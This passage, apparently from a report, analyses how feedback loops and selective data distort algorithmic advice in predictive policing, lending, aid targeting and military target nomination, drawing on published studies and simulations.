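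When Ensign and colleagues applied the filter to PredPol's input in simulated years of Oakland patrols, the forecasts were noisy but varied around the correct proportions. Without the filter, the forecasts swung widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right level. The filter requires a known, nonzero chance of a patrol for every incident. It also assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both areas. If officers search people more readily in A, equal numbers of visits will still produce more incidents there, and the filter will preserve the difference.

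### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland figures come from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), which ran PredPol's published algorithm on real police records. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because it can be measured without police data. They estimated the number of drug users in each part of the city by combining a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population built to match Oakland's demographics. They found that drug use was spread fairly evenly among residents, but the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and poor, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

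Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm make a forecast for every day of 2011. Following its forecasts would have exposed black residents to targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. This part of the study had no feedback, so the disparity came from the old records. They then added feedback by increasing recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and using the extra crimes in later forecasts. The gap between the algorithm's estimates for the targeted places and those for the rest of the city kept growing.

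The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation is weak evidence of how fast a real loop would run. Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum added that the feedback result doesn't depend on where drug use really happens. Even a representative set of records would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the forecasts and found extra crime.

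### The Los Angeles trial

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial with real officers. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps of 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days, and a police analyst chose them on the others. The officers didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had chosen the boxes. The analysis covers 510 days across the three divisions.

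The shares of arrestees who were black, Latino or white did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days. Total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the boxes, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were 7.0% on analyst days and 5.6% on algorithm days in North Hollywood, 10.3% and 10.7% in Southwest, and 14.9% and 8.5% in Foothill. Only the Foothill difference was statistically significant.

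This is good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not make arrests more racially skewed during those months, but weak evidence about feedback loops. The trial compared two ways of concentrating patrols, so any bias common to both would cancel out. It also randomised days rather than neighbourhoods, so incidents from an algorithm day could affect the analyst's map the following week. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which the police mostly hear about from victims. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses data on arrests or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

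Older methods can also produce the loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, using the city's crime records. It compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where recent incidents were densest. In most of the eight scenarios, PredPol was both more accurate and fairer on average. But under PredPol the inequality of patrols between neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight, compared with six for a hot-spot map based on one month of data and three for a map based on a longer history. When PredPol used records of aggravated assault, its patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods, and when it used all crimes, they drifted towards White ones in most scenarios. In the simulation, as in the urn model, patrols find crime but never prevent it.

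### When patrols prevent crime

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) tested that assumption in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added two types of burglary to the crimes they based their forecasts on, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers saw with similar ones they would have seen without the change.

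Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, from an average of 9.3, and did not move to the surrounding streets. Calls about gunfire rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, a large increase against an average of 0.49. There was weaker evidence of a rise in traffic incidents, which police seldom record unless an officer is present. So the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. The next forecast for a box falls if a patrol deters burglars, but rises if the patrol finds offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded.

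Serious crime fell by several times as much as gunfire calls rose, so in this system a patrol's immediate effect was probably to lower the forecast for the same box. This can lead to the opposite mistake from the one in the urn model. An adviser that doesn't know about the patrols may see little crime in a box that officers have kept safe, and recommend sending them elsewhere.

### Is it enough to use only reported crime?

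Developers of these systems can reply to the urn model that they don't use discovered incidents, though this isn't true of every system. A PredPol representative told the news site Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that the company avoided drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. A field experiment in Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), likewise chose crimes whose reporting was less likely to depend on whether police were nearby. Officers there made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, so arrests could hardly have driven a feedback loop. In Shreveport, Louisiana, however, the police tested a model whose inputs included recent arrests of juveniles.

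Leaving out discovered incidents does remove the urn's mechanism, but the remaining data can still mislead because people in some places report less of the crime they suffer. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá, where the share of victims who said they had gone to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across 19 districts. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes alone and had it pick 50 hot spots a day. In Usaquén, where reporting was lowest, it picked only 20% as many hot spots as there really were. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it picked 126% as many. A place in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a place in Kennedy to be picked. Dividing the forecasts by each district's reporting rate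 roughly corrected the number of hot spots in each district, but often did not correct which streets they were on.

The Bogotá simulation has no patrols, so its errors are a fixed bias. They would become a feedback loop if policing changed how much people report. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research showing that residents are more willing to report crime when they see the police as just and legitimate, and that their earlier dealings with officers also affect their willingness. Patrols that residents resent could therefore reduce reports, making the area look safer and drawing police away from people who still need them. By contrast, Jabri suggests that people may be more willing to report gunfire when officers are nearby, and gunfire calls were one of the inputs to that jurisdiction's forecasts. Some of those calls may have come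 from the officers themselves, though, and the data don't show how many.

A resident's report also enters the data only if police record it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) separates a resident's decision to report a crime from an officer's decision to record it. In its example from Kensington, police tended to accept middle-class complaints and reject those of white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. Restricting the data to reported crime therefore weakens the loop but doesn't rule it out. Apart from Jabri's, there are few measurements of how strong the loop remains in real deployments.

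### Use and regulation in 2025 and 2026

PredPol had customers in almost sixty American cities by 2015. American police still use forecasting, but opinion on its value is divided. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (July 2026) calls careful and transparent forecasting a natural extension of hot-spot policing but says that other applications have had more mixed results. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes departments also using AI to draft reports and analyse evidence, so some of the records that later systems learn from will be partly machine-written.

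Forecasts about people can lead police directly to incidents. In September 2026, a Techdirt article relayed a finding by 404 Media that the US Border Patrol's predictive policing units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime. Anything officers find in those cars enters the record only because of the forecast. To use such finds as evidence that their forecasts work, the units would need to know how often stops of other drivers turn up the same things.

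Walker-Smith's *PoliceAI* (2026) reports that the British government launched a national centre in June 2026 to develop, pilot and scale up AI for the police in England and Wales. Its stated aims are to speed up investigations and cut paperwork, which IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) says could free 3,000 officers for frontline duties. *Policing and AI*, from the British research network SPRITE+, lists the prediction of crime hot spots among current pilots and applications. The campaign group Liberty says in *Demand Limits on Police AI* that police forecast offenders and victims as well as places, without proper oversight. It wants binding rules on what data police can feed into AI systems, a traceable record of each decision and an independent regulator.

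Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban applies to predictions about individuals, so it doesn't cover maps of where burglaries are likely, although the Act has a separate rule on feedback loops.

### What an adviser would need to know

Suppose an adviser receives a table with 90 incidents in area A and 10 in area B. The police would record these numbers if A had nine times as much crime and both areas had the same number of patrols, or if crime were equal and A had nine times as many patrols. The adviser can't tell which is true from the table alone. If it also learns that officers made 900 visits to A and 100 to B, it can calculate that they found a crime on 10% of visits to each.

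The input needs a patrol history that shows where officers went, when, for how long and in what numbers, including places where they found nothing. It should also record why they went, because following the software's map shows its influence in a way that answering a call does not. Police can collect such data. In the Los Angeles trial, officers used the computers in their cars to log when they entered and left each box, but the jurisdiction that Jabri studied kept no record of where its patrol cars were.

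Each incident record also needs to show whether a resident called, an officer came across the incident, or someone found it during a stop prompted by a forecast. An adviser could then compare trends in residents' reports and police discoveries. If discoveries in an area rise with the number of patrols while residents' reports stay flat, the extra patrols are a likelier explanation than more crime. If reports change too, the adviser can't tell from these data alone whether crime has changed or only people's willingness to call. A survey asking residents about crimes they did not report would help, but few cities have one detailed enough to compare neighbourhoods.

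Without any of this, an adviser can still look for odd patterns. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of areas that have similar crime records, and flags the ones that stand out. This can show an analyst where to look, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the record. To apply Ensign and colleagues' correction, the adviser would also need its own past forecasts and the chance each area had of receiving a patrol. If a force always sends its officers to the top 20 boxes, that chance is zero everywhere else, and the incidents they discover can't show what they would have found there.

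## What can a lender learn from loans it refuses or reprices?

A lender that refuses an applicant gets no record of whether that person would have repaid the loan, whereas police may still get calls from people on a street they never patrol. Approved loans can mislead too, because a lender that sees an applicant as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. Applicants who learn what the lender looks for may also change those details before they apply.

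### Weighting the approved loans

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, and the lender's model rates 500 low-risk and 500 high-risk. The lender approves all the low-risk applicants, of whom 25 default. It also approves 50 high-risk applicants, picked at random, of whom 15 default. The default rate among approved loans is 40 out of 550, or 7.3%. That is far too low an estimate for all 1,000 applicants, because low-risk people make up 91% of the borrowers but only half of the applicants.

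*Inverse-probability weighting*, also called the Horvitz-Thompson method, restores the proportions of the applicant pool. (Police could also use it to keep all their patrol data.) Each borrower is weighted by 1/π, where π is the probability that the lender would approve someone like them. Low-risk borrowers had a probability of 1, so each counts once, while high-risk borrowers had a probability of 0.1, so each counts ten times and represents nine refused applicants as well as themselves. The estimated number of defaults is 25/1 + 15/0.1 = 175, or 17.5% of all applicants.

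The method is right on average over all the random draws the lender might have made, but the estimate from a single draw can be far from the true rate. One more default among the 50 approved high-risk applicants would have raised the estimate by one percentage point. The estimate's standard error is about 3 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 11.5% to 23.5%. If the lender had approved only five high-risk applicants, each default would have added 10 points, and the standard error would also have been about 10 points.

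With no high-risk approvals, the method fails. The formula then gives 25 defaults per 1,000 applicants, or 2.5%, which is correct only if every high-risk applicant would have repaid. The records fit a rate of 52.5% just as well, and more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range. Groups with no approvals can make up a large share of a lender's applications. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Of these, 180,903 had credit scores below the minimum of 660, and none led to a loan.

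The weights also depend on knowing how the lender chose. If a loan officer had picked the 50 high-risk applicants who seemed most trustworthy in person, the other 450 would probably have defaulted more often than those 50, and the lender couldn't tell this from the recorded features. Mansouri handles this by assuming a limit, Γ, on how far the odds of default can differ between approved and refused applicants who look the same on paper. With Γ = 2, if 30% of the 50 approved applicants default, the rate among the 450 refused could be anywhere from 18% to 46%. The rate for all 1,000 applicants then lies between 11.9% and 24.8%, ignoring sampling error. The lender can't estimate Γ from the loan records, so it has to justify its choice with outside knowledge.

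Ignoring hidden differences can lead a lender to pick the wrong model. Mansouri hid some known repayments in a way that depended on the outcome, then compared pairs of models by their worst errors. Assuming no hidden difference (Γ = 1) gave a ranking in all 120 comparisons, but 16 of those rankings were wrong. Using the true limit of Γ = 3 in the 60 comparisons based on the worst 5% of errors gave 37 correct rankings and left the other 23 undecided.

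### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long tried to fill the gap with *reject inference*, a family of methods that use rejected applicants' details to correct a model, usually by assigning them estimated outcomes. Each method needs an assumption that the approved loans can't check. The most common one is that approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded features would repay equally often. Statisticians call this *missing at random*, and write it as

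P(approved | x, y) = P(approved | x),

where x stands for the features and y for the outcome. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain that the assumption can hold if a lender always follows a score that it calculates from x. It fails if, for example, staff turn down people because of a court judgment that isn't in the data.

Kozodoi and colleagues could test these methods properly because Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random. In the random sample, 66% of loans went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the company's ordinary approved loans. The researchers trained models on the ordinary records and judged them on the random sample. The last column of the table gives the share of loans that would go bad if the lender approved the 20% to 40% of applicants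 whom each model rated safest.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | What it assumes | AUC | Bad loans among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Patterns among approved borrowers hold for everyone | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | None would have repaid | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them with a model fitted to approved loans | That model also works for rejected applicants | 0.803 | 24.6% |
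| Label them at a higher default rate in each score band | The lender knows how much riskier they are | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Model approval and default jointly (Heckman's method) | Unrecorded influences on the two follow a known form | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble them | Outcomes are missing at random, and the lender approved some similar people | 0.804 | 23.5% |
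| Label only confident cases not too unlike approved borrowers | Predictions carry over to these nearby cases | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the methods barely improved on ignoring the rejected applicants. The best, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed themselves, cut bad loans by less than two percentage points. Counting every rejected applicant as bad did worst, even though most of them probably would have defaulted. Monedo used to approve between 20% and 40% of applicants, so if the random sample is typical, 73% to 84% of those it refused would have defaulted.

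Reject inference helped much more with judging a model than with training one. When the researchers tested a model on approved loans alone, the estimated AUC typically missed the true value by 0.12. When they added rejected applicants, with outcomes drawn at random from probabilities based on earlier scores, the error fell to 0.01.

Other recent work is more sceptical of reject inference. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. It concludes that the data do not identify what reject inference is meant to correct. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that over repeated retraining, such methods can raise accuracy while recall (the share of relevant cases that a model catches) collapses.

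Checking rejections with a model fitted to approved applicants can also be circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of loans to small Malaysian firms, found that such a model placed none of the rejected applicants in its low-risk category. The paper treats this as a sign that the rejections were well founded. But the comparison includes no repayment data for the rejected firms, so the lender and the model could both be wrong about them.

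Real outcomes from other loans are more useful. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) judges rejected applicants by how they repay their other loans. This is possible because more than 90% of the applicants in its data had at least one other loan on their credit report, but it reveals little about people whom every lender refuses. Differences between loan officers can also help, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains. If applications are assigned to officers at random, the repayment records of the extra people a lenient officer approves show how some of a strict officer's refusals would have turned out.

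### Does a higher interest rate cause default?

Lenders charge risky borrowers more, so a link between high rates and default in loan records doesn't show that high rates cause default. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender could account for repricing by forecasting default separately for each interest rate. The lender would need P(default | do(rate)), the probability that borrowers default if it charges them that rate regardless of their risk. Its records supply only P(default | rate), the probability of default among borrowers who were charged that rate.

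A randomised trial can supply the first quantity. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial with 144,000 holders of a Mexican credit card for people with little or no credit history. For 26 months from March 2007, the bank charged each of them a randomly assigned annual rate of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%. About 19% defaulted. Cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points, while officials at Mexico's central bank had predicted a drop of 8.6 points. The cut had no effect on default among the newest borrowers.

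The bank also doubled some customers' minimum payments. This raised default by 0.8 percentage points during the 26-month trial but lowered it by 1 percentage point afterwards, possibly because these customers had run up less debt. A lender that used only the trial data would have wrongly concluded that higher minimum payments increase default in the long run.

These results suggest that the feedback loop through price is fairly weak, at least for this card. Suppose a lender adds one point of interest for every extra point of forecast default. In the trial, 30 points of interest changed default by 2.5 points, so the reaction function would have a slope of about 0.08, compared with 0.5 in the petrol example. If the lender wrongly raised a forecast by 12 points, the higher interest rate would cause only about one extra point of default. The forecast would look wrong, and retraining would soon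 correct most of the error.

That calculation assumes a linear response, and other loans may take a larger share of a borrower's income. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that losing 1,000 pesos of cash over 18 months raised default by 0.36 to 0.51 percentage points, whether the cause was interest, a higher minimum payment or a lost job. Losing a job had about seven times the effect of the 30-percentage-point rate change because it cost people far more money. But lost cash may not be the only factor. In a randomised trial of debt relief, Aydın (2024, *Forbearance vs. Interest Rates*) found that late payment responded most to a lower interest rate, even though this reduced borrowers' payments least.

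A high rate could also be linked to default because it puts off safer customers. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated this from the effect of paying the rate. A South African lender mailed offers at random interest rates to about 58,000 former clients, and 4,348 took out loans. After clients accepted the advertised rate, the lender surprised some of them with a lower one. Comparing default among clients who had accepted the same advertised rate but paid different rates gave an estimate of the effect of paying more. Comparing clients who paid the same rate but had accepted different advertised rates gave an estimate of the effect of attracting different customers. Neither effect was clearly different from zero.

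In a third random draw, the lender promised some clients the same low rate on further loans for a year if they kept up their repayments. The result was clearer, with these clients defaulting 13% to 21% less than average. So a lender's pricing rule can affect repayment through what borrowers expect to pay later, even when the current rate has little effect.

Credit limits affect debt as well. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2015) studied 743 cut-offs at which American card issuers raised borrowers' limits. Among people with credit scores below 660, each extra dollar of limit led to 59 cents of extra borrowing. That figure measures debt rather than default, but many credit models use debt as an input, so a limit based on a score can change the borrower's next score.

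### Gaming and real improvement

Kehrenberg and colleagues think it is harder to correct for applicants who change their own features. Some of these changes are gaming, which improves a feature but not the chance of repayment. For example, an applicant might pay off a credit card with an unrecorded loan from a cousin. Another might pay off a card by spending less, which does make them a safer borrower.

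The default rate can help distinguish gaming from real improvement. Imagine 400 applicants with low card balances, of whom 5% default, and 100 with high balances, of whom 15% default. The lender announces that it favours low balances, and all 100 clear their cards. If they are gaming, 15 of them still default, and the rate among low-balance applicants rises from 5% to 7%. If they have become as safe as the others, it stays at 5%. The lender can only see which happens if it approves these applicants. In practice, those who respond to the announcement may also have been safer to begin with. Telling a random half of applicants what the model rewards would remove that doubt.

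The South African promise of cheaper loans is good evidence of a real change in clients' behaviour, because the lender assigned it at random and it affected repayment itself. The trial doesn't show how clients managed to repay. Some may have earned more or spent less, while others may have fallen behind with a different lender. Better records would help show which. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an Asian micro-lender that notes how many instalments a borrower repaid with help from family or friends.

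### When approval lowers a borrower's score

A loan can also change a borrower's features when the borrower isn't trying to influence them. As Baumann notes, repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. Liu, Dean and colleagues found in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) that common fairness rules, such as approving equal shares of two groups, can lower a disadvantaged group's scores over time, even where a lender that cared only about profit would not have lowered them.

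The arithmetic is simple. Say that repayment adds 50 points to a score and default takes away 100. A borrower who repays with probability p can expect a change of

50p − 100(1 − p) = 150p − 100,

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. If a lender approves 100 people who each have a 60% chance of repaying, about 60 gain 50 points and 40 lose 100, so the group's average falls by 10 points.

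Whether a fairness rule helps therefore depends on how far it extends lending. A lender that earns $1 on a repaid loan and loses $4 on a default makes money on average only when the borrower's chance of repaying is above 80%. If a rule pushes it to lend to people between 67% and 80%, it loses money but their scores rise on average. Below 67%, the lender loses money and borrowers' scores fall on average. A score is only part of a person's welfare, though, and a loan that ends in default may still have paid for an urgent repair.

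### Are random approvals worth the cost?

Random approvals give every kind of applicant a chance of being observed, much as the corrections to the urn model of policing require, but they are expensive. If a repaid loan earns $150 and a default loses $600 in the example with 1,000 applicants, the 50 high-risk loans lose $3,750 in total. In return, they narrow the range for the overall default rate from 2.5% to 52.5% down to about 11.5% to 23.5%. The lender would break even on high-risk loans at a default rate of 20%. Its estimate for that group is 30%, but the interval runs from 18% to 42% and so includes the break-even rate. Even 50 loans therefore don't quite settle whether lending to this group would lose money.

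The Asian micro-lender that Hu and colleagues studied approved every applicant for three weeks, making 5,999 loans of around $450 each. It had previously approved 44% of applications. The people it refused had lower incomes and less education, and 13% of them owned a home, compared with 22% of those it approved. A model trained only on approved loans therefore has the least evidence about poorer applicants, and its mistakes about them are the least likely to be discovered. The trial let the researchers test a model that also learned from rejected applications. That model improved accuracy by 7.1% and profit by 9.0%.

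A lender may not need to approve everyone to learn this much. In another test on loans with hidden outcomes, Mansouri revealed the outcomes whose absence most affected the estimated risk. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed 61% of the ambiguity, while revealing the same share at random removed 16%. Those loans already existed, so the test leaves out the cost of making new ones. A lender could still use the idea by giving some applicants a higher chance of approval than others, as long as it records each probability and sets none to zero.

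One objection to a lottery is that it treats identical applicants differently, but it doesn't reduce anyone's chance of a loan if the lender would otherwise have refused them all. The stronger objection is that the lender gains information while borrowers who default are left with debt and a damaged record. How serious this is depends on the default rate. With the point changes assumed above, the 50 high-risk borrowers in the example gain 5 points on average, but borrowers like those in Monedo's random sample would lose 49. Offering smaller loans would limit the harm, though a lender can't assume that someone who repays $100 would also repay $1,000.

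### Asking a language model about other interest rates

Language models offer a cheaper way to guess what would have happened on different terms. Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 to predict the return on LendingClub loans, first at the rates borrowers paid and then at alternative rates. This models one effect of the lender's decision, how price affects repayment, but it measures success by the lender's return and not by what happens to the borrower's finances or later credit score.

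At the actual rates, GPT-3.5's predictions explained 1.97% of the variation in returns with a simple prompt, and 2.84% with a prompt that included a conventional model's forecast and instructions to reason step by step as several imagined experts. A conventional method explained 3.48% on its own. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so newer models may well do better.

The answers at the alternative rates are harder to check, because nobody observed those outcomes. Yang relied on the model's accuracy at the actual rates, which the paper calls necessary but not sufficient, and on whether its reasoning was coherent. Neither shows that the predicted effect of a rate change is the right size. The Mexican officials presumably had coherent reasons too, but their forecast was more than three times too high. A better check would be to have a language model predict the result of a randomised interest-rate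 trial too recent to be in its training data.

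## What happens to the evidence when advice selects targets for aid or attack?

Some borrowers make themselves look safer than they are, while people who hope for aid have a reason to look poorer. Governments that can't directly observe poverty predict it from other signs, and households may change those signs once they know which ones count. Armed forces also work from indirect signs when AI systems help them nominate people or buildings for attack. Researchers have measured how targeting for aid changes the evidence, but outsiders mostly have to infer how targeting for attack does.

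### Predicting poverty from possessions and phones

In many poorer countries, most households pay no tax, so the government has no record of what they earn. To decide who gets aid, it often uses a *proxy means test*, which predicts a household's income from things an official can see or ask about, such as its roof, refrigerator or motorcycle. Statisticians derive the prediction formula from survey data. Enumerators then go door to door asking about possessions, and households with a low enough predicted income qualify.

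Phone records can replace household visits in deciding who receives aid. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's government chose recipients of emergency cash with a model trained on survey, satellite and phone data. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* reports that the model helped enrol 138,500 people and that Malawi, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of Congo have since adapted it. In a Bangladeshi pilot, the charity GiveDirectly found that phone data worked as well as survey-based methods and cost less. But the predictions are far from perfect. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) describes a test in Afghanistan in which phone data identified the poorest households with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.73 for a list of assets. Combining phone data with survey answers raised the AUC to 0.78.

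### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia's government questions about 25 million households in this way every three or four years. For the 2015 round, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues randomly assigned the country's 34 provinces to different versions of the form (*The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, 2020). Some versions asked whether the household owned a flat-screen television, and others asked how many rooms it had. In a separate national survey about six months later, households in provinces where the form had asked about televisions were 15% less likely to report owning one. Sales figures from shops showed no fall. The researchers estimate that at least 96% of the drop came from changes in what people reported, not in what they owned. A year later the difference had disappeared.

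The separate survey played no part in deciding who received aid, so households gained nothing by hiding a television from it. But Indonesia calculates poverty rates from that survey, and governments use surveys to derive their targeting formulas. A question in one round of targeting could distort the data behind the next formula, even if nobody changes what they buy. The researchers could detect the problem here because shops' sales figures didn't depend on what households reported.

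People sometimes give up the asset itself. When England and Scotland taxed windows as a sign of wealth, householders boarded them up. Indonesian families had less reason to do this because the formula was secret and used dozens of characteristics, so nobody could tell how much one television mattered.

In Colombia, local officials contributed to the manipulation of the formula that scored households for social programs. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that the number of households scoring right at the eligibility cut-off jumped suddenly when local officials received the formula. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) put the amount involved at 7% of the national health and social security budget.

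Aid can also change the proxies for poverty without any deception. A family that spends a payment on a television will look less poor in the next census. If the payment has lifted the family out of poverty for good, the new prediction is right. If the family still depends on the money, the programme may cut off the payments even though they are the reason it looks less poor.

### Rules that expect people to respond

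How far people change a proxy depends on how much effort it takes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in Nairobi and used the results in a prediction rule. Their 1,557 participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app paid them randomly chosen amounts to change one habit, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call.

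The model behind the rule is short. Suppose a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour x, and moving away from the natural level x₀ costs a person ½c(x − x₀)². The person does best by choosing

x = x₀ + β/c.

A standard rule for guessing income deducted about 0.4 US cents for each text message sent, because high earners sent fewer. The model predicts that people who know the rule will send about 11 fewer texts a week, because the estimated c for texts, which measures how hard the behavior is to change, is only 0.035. The rule also paid 0.6 cents for each outgoing call, but calls are harder to change, with a c of 0.48, so it should produce only about one extra call.

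People at the 90th percentile of skill at changing their habits found it twice as easy as people at the 10th, so the number of texts came to reflect this skill as well as income. If everyone had sent 11 fewer texts, the rule could have reduced every payment by the same amount. The new rule accounted for the differences in advance by putting less weight on habits that are easy to change. It deducted about 0.1 cents per text, which should reduce texting by only three texts a week.

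In the last stage, the app paid people if their phone use made them look like a certain type of person, such as a high earner. Only some of them could see the formula. Under the standard rule, the typical error in a payment (the root mean squared error) was $3.78 when the formula was secret and $4.64 when people could see it, an increase of 23%. Under the new rule, the error was $4.13 when people could see the formula, 9.3% above the standard rule's error when secret. However, the new rule should do slightly worse than the standard one if nobody changes their phone use in response.

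The trial is good evidence that a rule can allow for people's responses before it is used, but it wasn't an aid programme. Participants tried to look rich or intelligent rather than poor, and they did so for small weekly sums. The predictions were also weak from the start, since phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income.

Secrecy worked fairly well over these few weeks. People who didn't know the formula changed their behavior in the wrong direction more often than the right one. But secrecy may stop working when more money is at stake. Björkegren and colleagues recount a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a digital lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day.

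Retraining is the other common remedy, but it can swing back and forth, as in the epidemic example. In a simulation the researchers designed to show a large effect, the retrained rules still hadn't settled after 1,000 rounds. Each had a squared error below 2 on its training data and above 1,000 once people responded to it. The rule that anticipated the response had a squared error of about 7 both before and after people responded.

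A government may not be able to pay people to change their habits just to measure c. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tried asking people hypothetical questions instead. According to their model, a rule built on the answers would capture about four fifths of the improvement for income, but none of it for intelligence.

### What is known about military systems

In military use, a *target nomination* is a proposal that a person or object may be a target, which someone else must then assess. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two Israeli systems that make such proposals. Lavender gives people a risk score based on signs such as their communications, social connections and changes of address. Gospel does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli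 intelligence analysts, so its error rate and how it learns from past strikes are hard to establish. Israel has played down the technology, comparing it to a glorified Excel sheet.

The United States has bought several systems, though less is public about how it uses them. Wood and colleagues report that Palantir has delivered two of its Titan vehicles to the army, and that little is known about Titan except that it uses AI to support targeting. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists defence contracts that involve language models. Thunderforge, a pilot for planning and wargaming with human oversight, began in March 2025. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon gave contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for work that included planning and intelligence. Drinkall only infers that Project Maven, which combines sensor data and helps with targeting, involves a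 language model. These contracts are evidence that the military wants such systems, but they don't show that a commander has used one to choose a target.

### How a strike could change later nominations

There appear to be no public measurements of feedback in any of these systems. The effects below are inferences from the kinds of evidence the systems use.

After a strike, the group under observation may disperse or change its habits, so the patterns that once identified its members no longer do. Civilians change their habits too. If frequent changes of address raise a person's score, as the reporting on Lavender suggests, families could get higher scores because they fled the bombing. An adviser that treats those moves as independent evidence would make the same mistake as software that treats crime recorded by extra patrols as evidence that crime has risen.

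A strike can also destroy sources of information. Informants may die or leave, and people may stop using the channels that analysts monitor. Fewer reports from an area could then mean that the threat has gone, that it has moved, or that nobody is in a position to report it. The adviser can't tell which from the number of reports alone. It would need to know which sources were still working, just as a policing adviser needs to know where officers went.

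Unverified nominations may enter the record as confirmed. Suppose investigators check 40 out of 100 nominations and find that 30 were correct and 10 were wrong. If a clerk enters the other 60 as correct because no one has disproved them, the record shows a success rate of 90%. The checked cases suggest 75%, and the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, because the 60 may differ from the 40. A model trained on that record would learn to nominate more cases like the unverified ones, and its measured accuracy would be high.

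These effects can pull in different directions. Dispersal and lost sources may hide a real threat, while false confirmations can create an apparent one.

### Language models with missing and conflicting reports

Two studies have tested language models on simulated military decisions. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios adapted from conflicts since 1945. It scored their recommendations from 0 to 1 on choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops. It then removed some of the information at random, or replaced it with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

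The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with full information. Its score fell to 0.74 with 40% of the information missing and to 0.52 with 60% missing. Conflicting reports had a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.48 when they affected 40% of the information. The models tended to rely on whatever simple figures remained, such as troop numbers, or to follow one of the conflicting reports and ignore the rest. They did not reliably become more cautious or ask for clarification.

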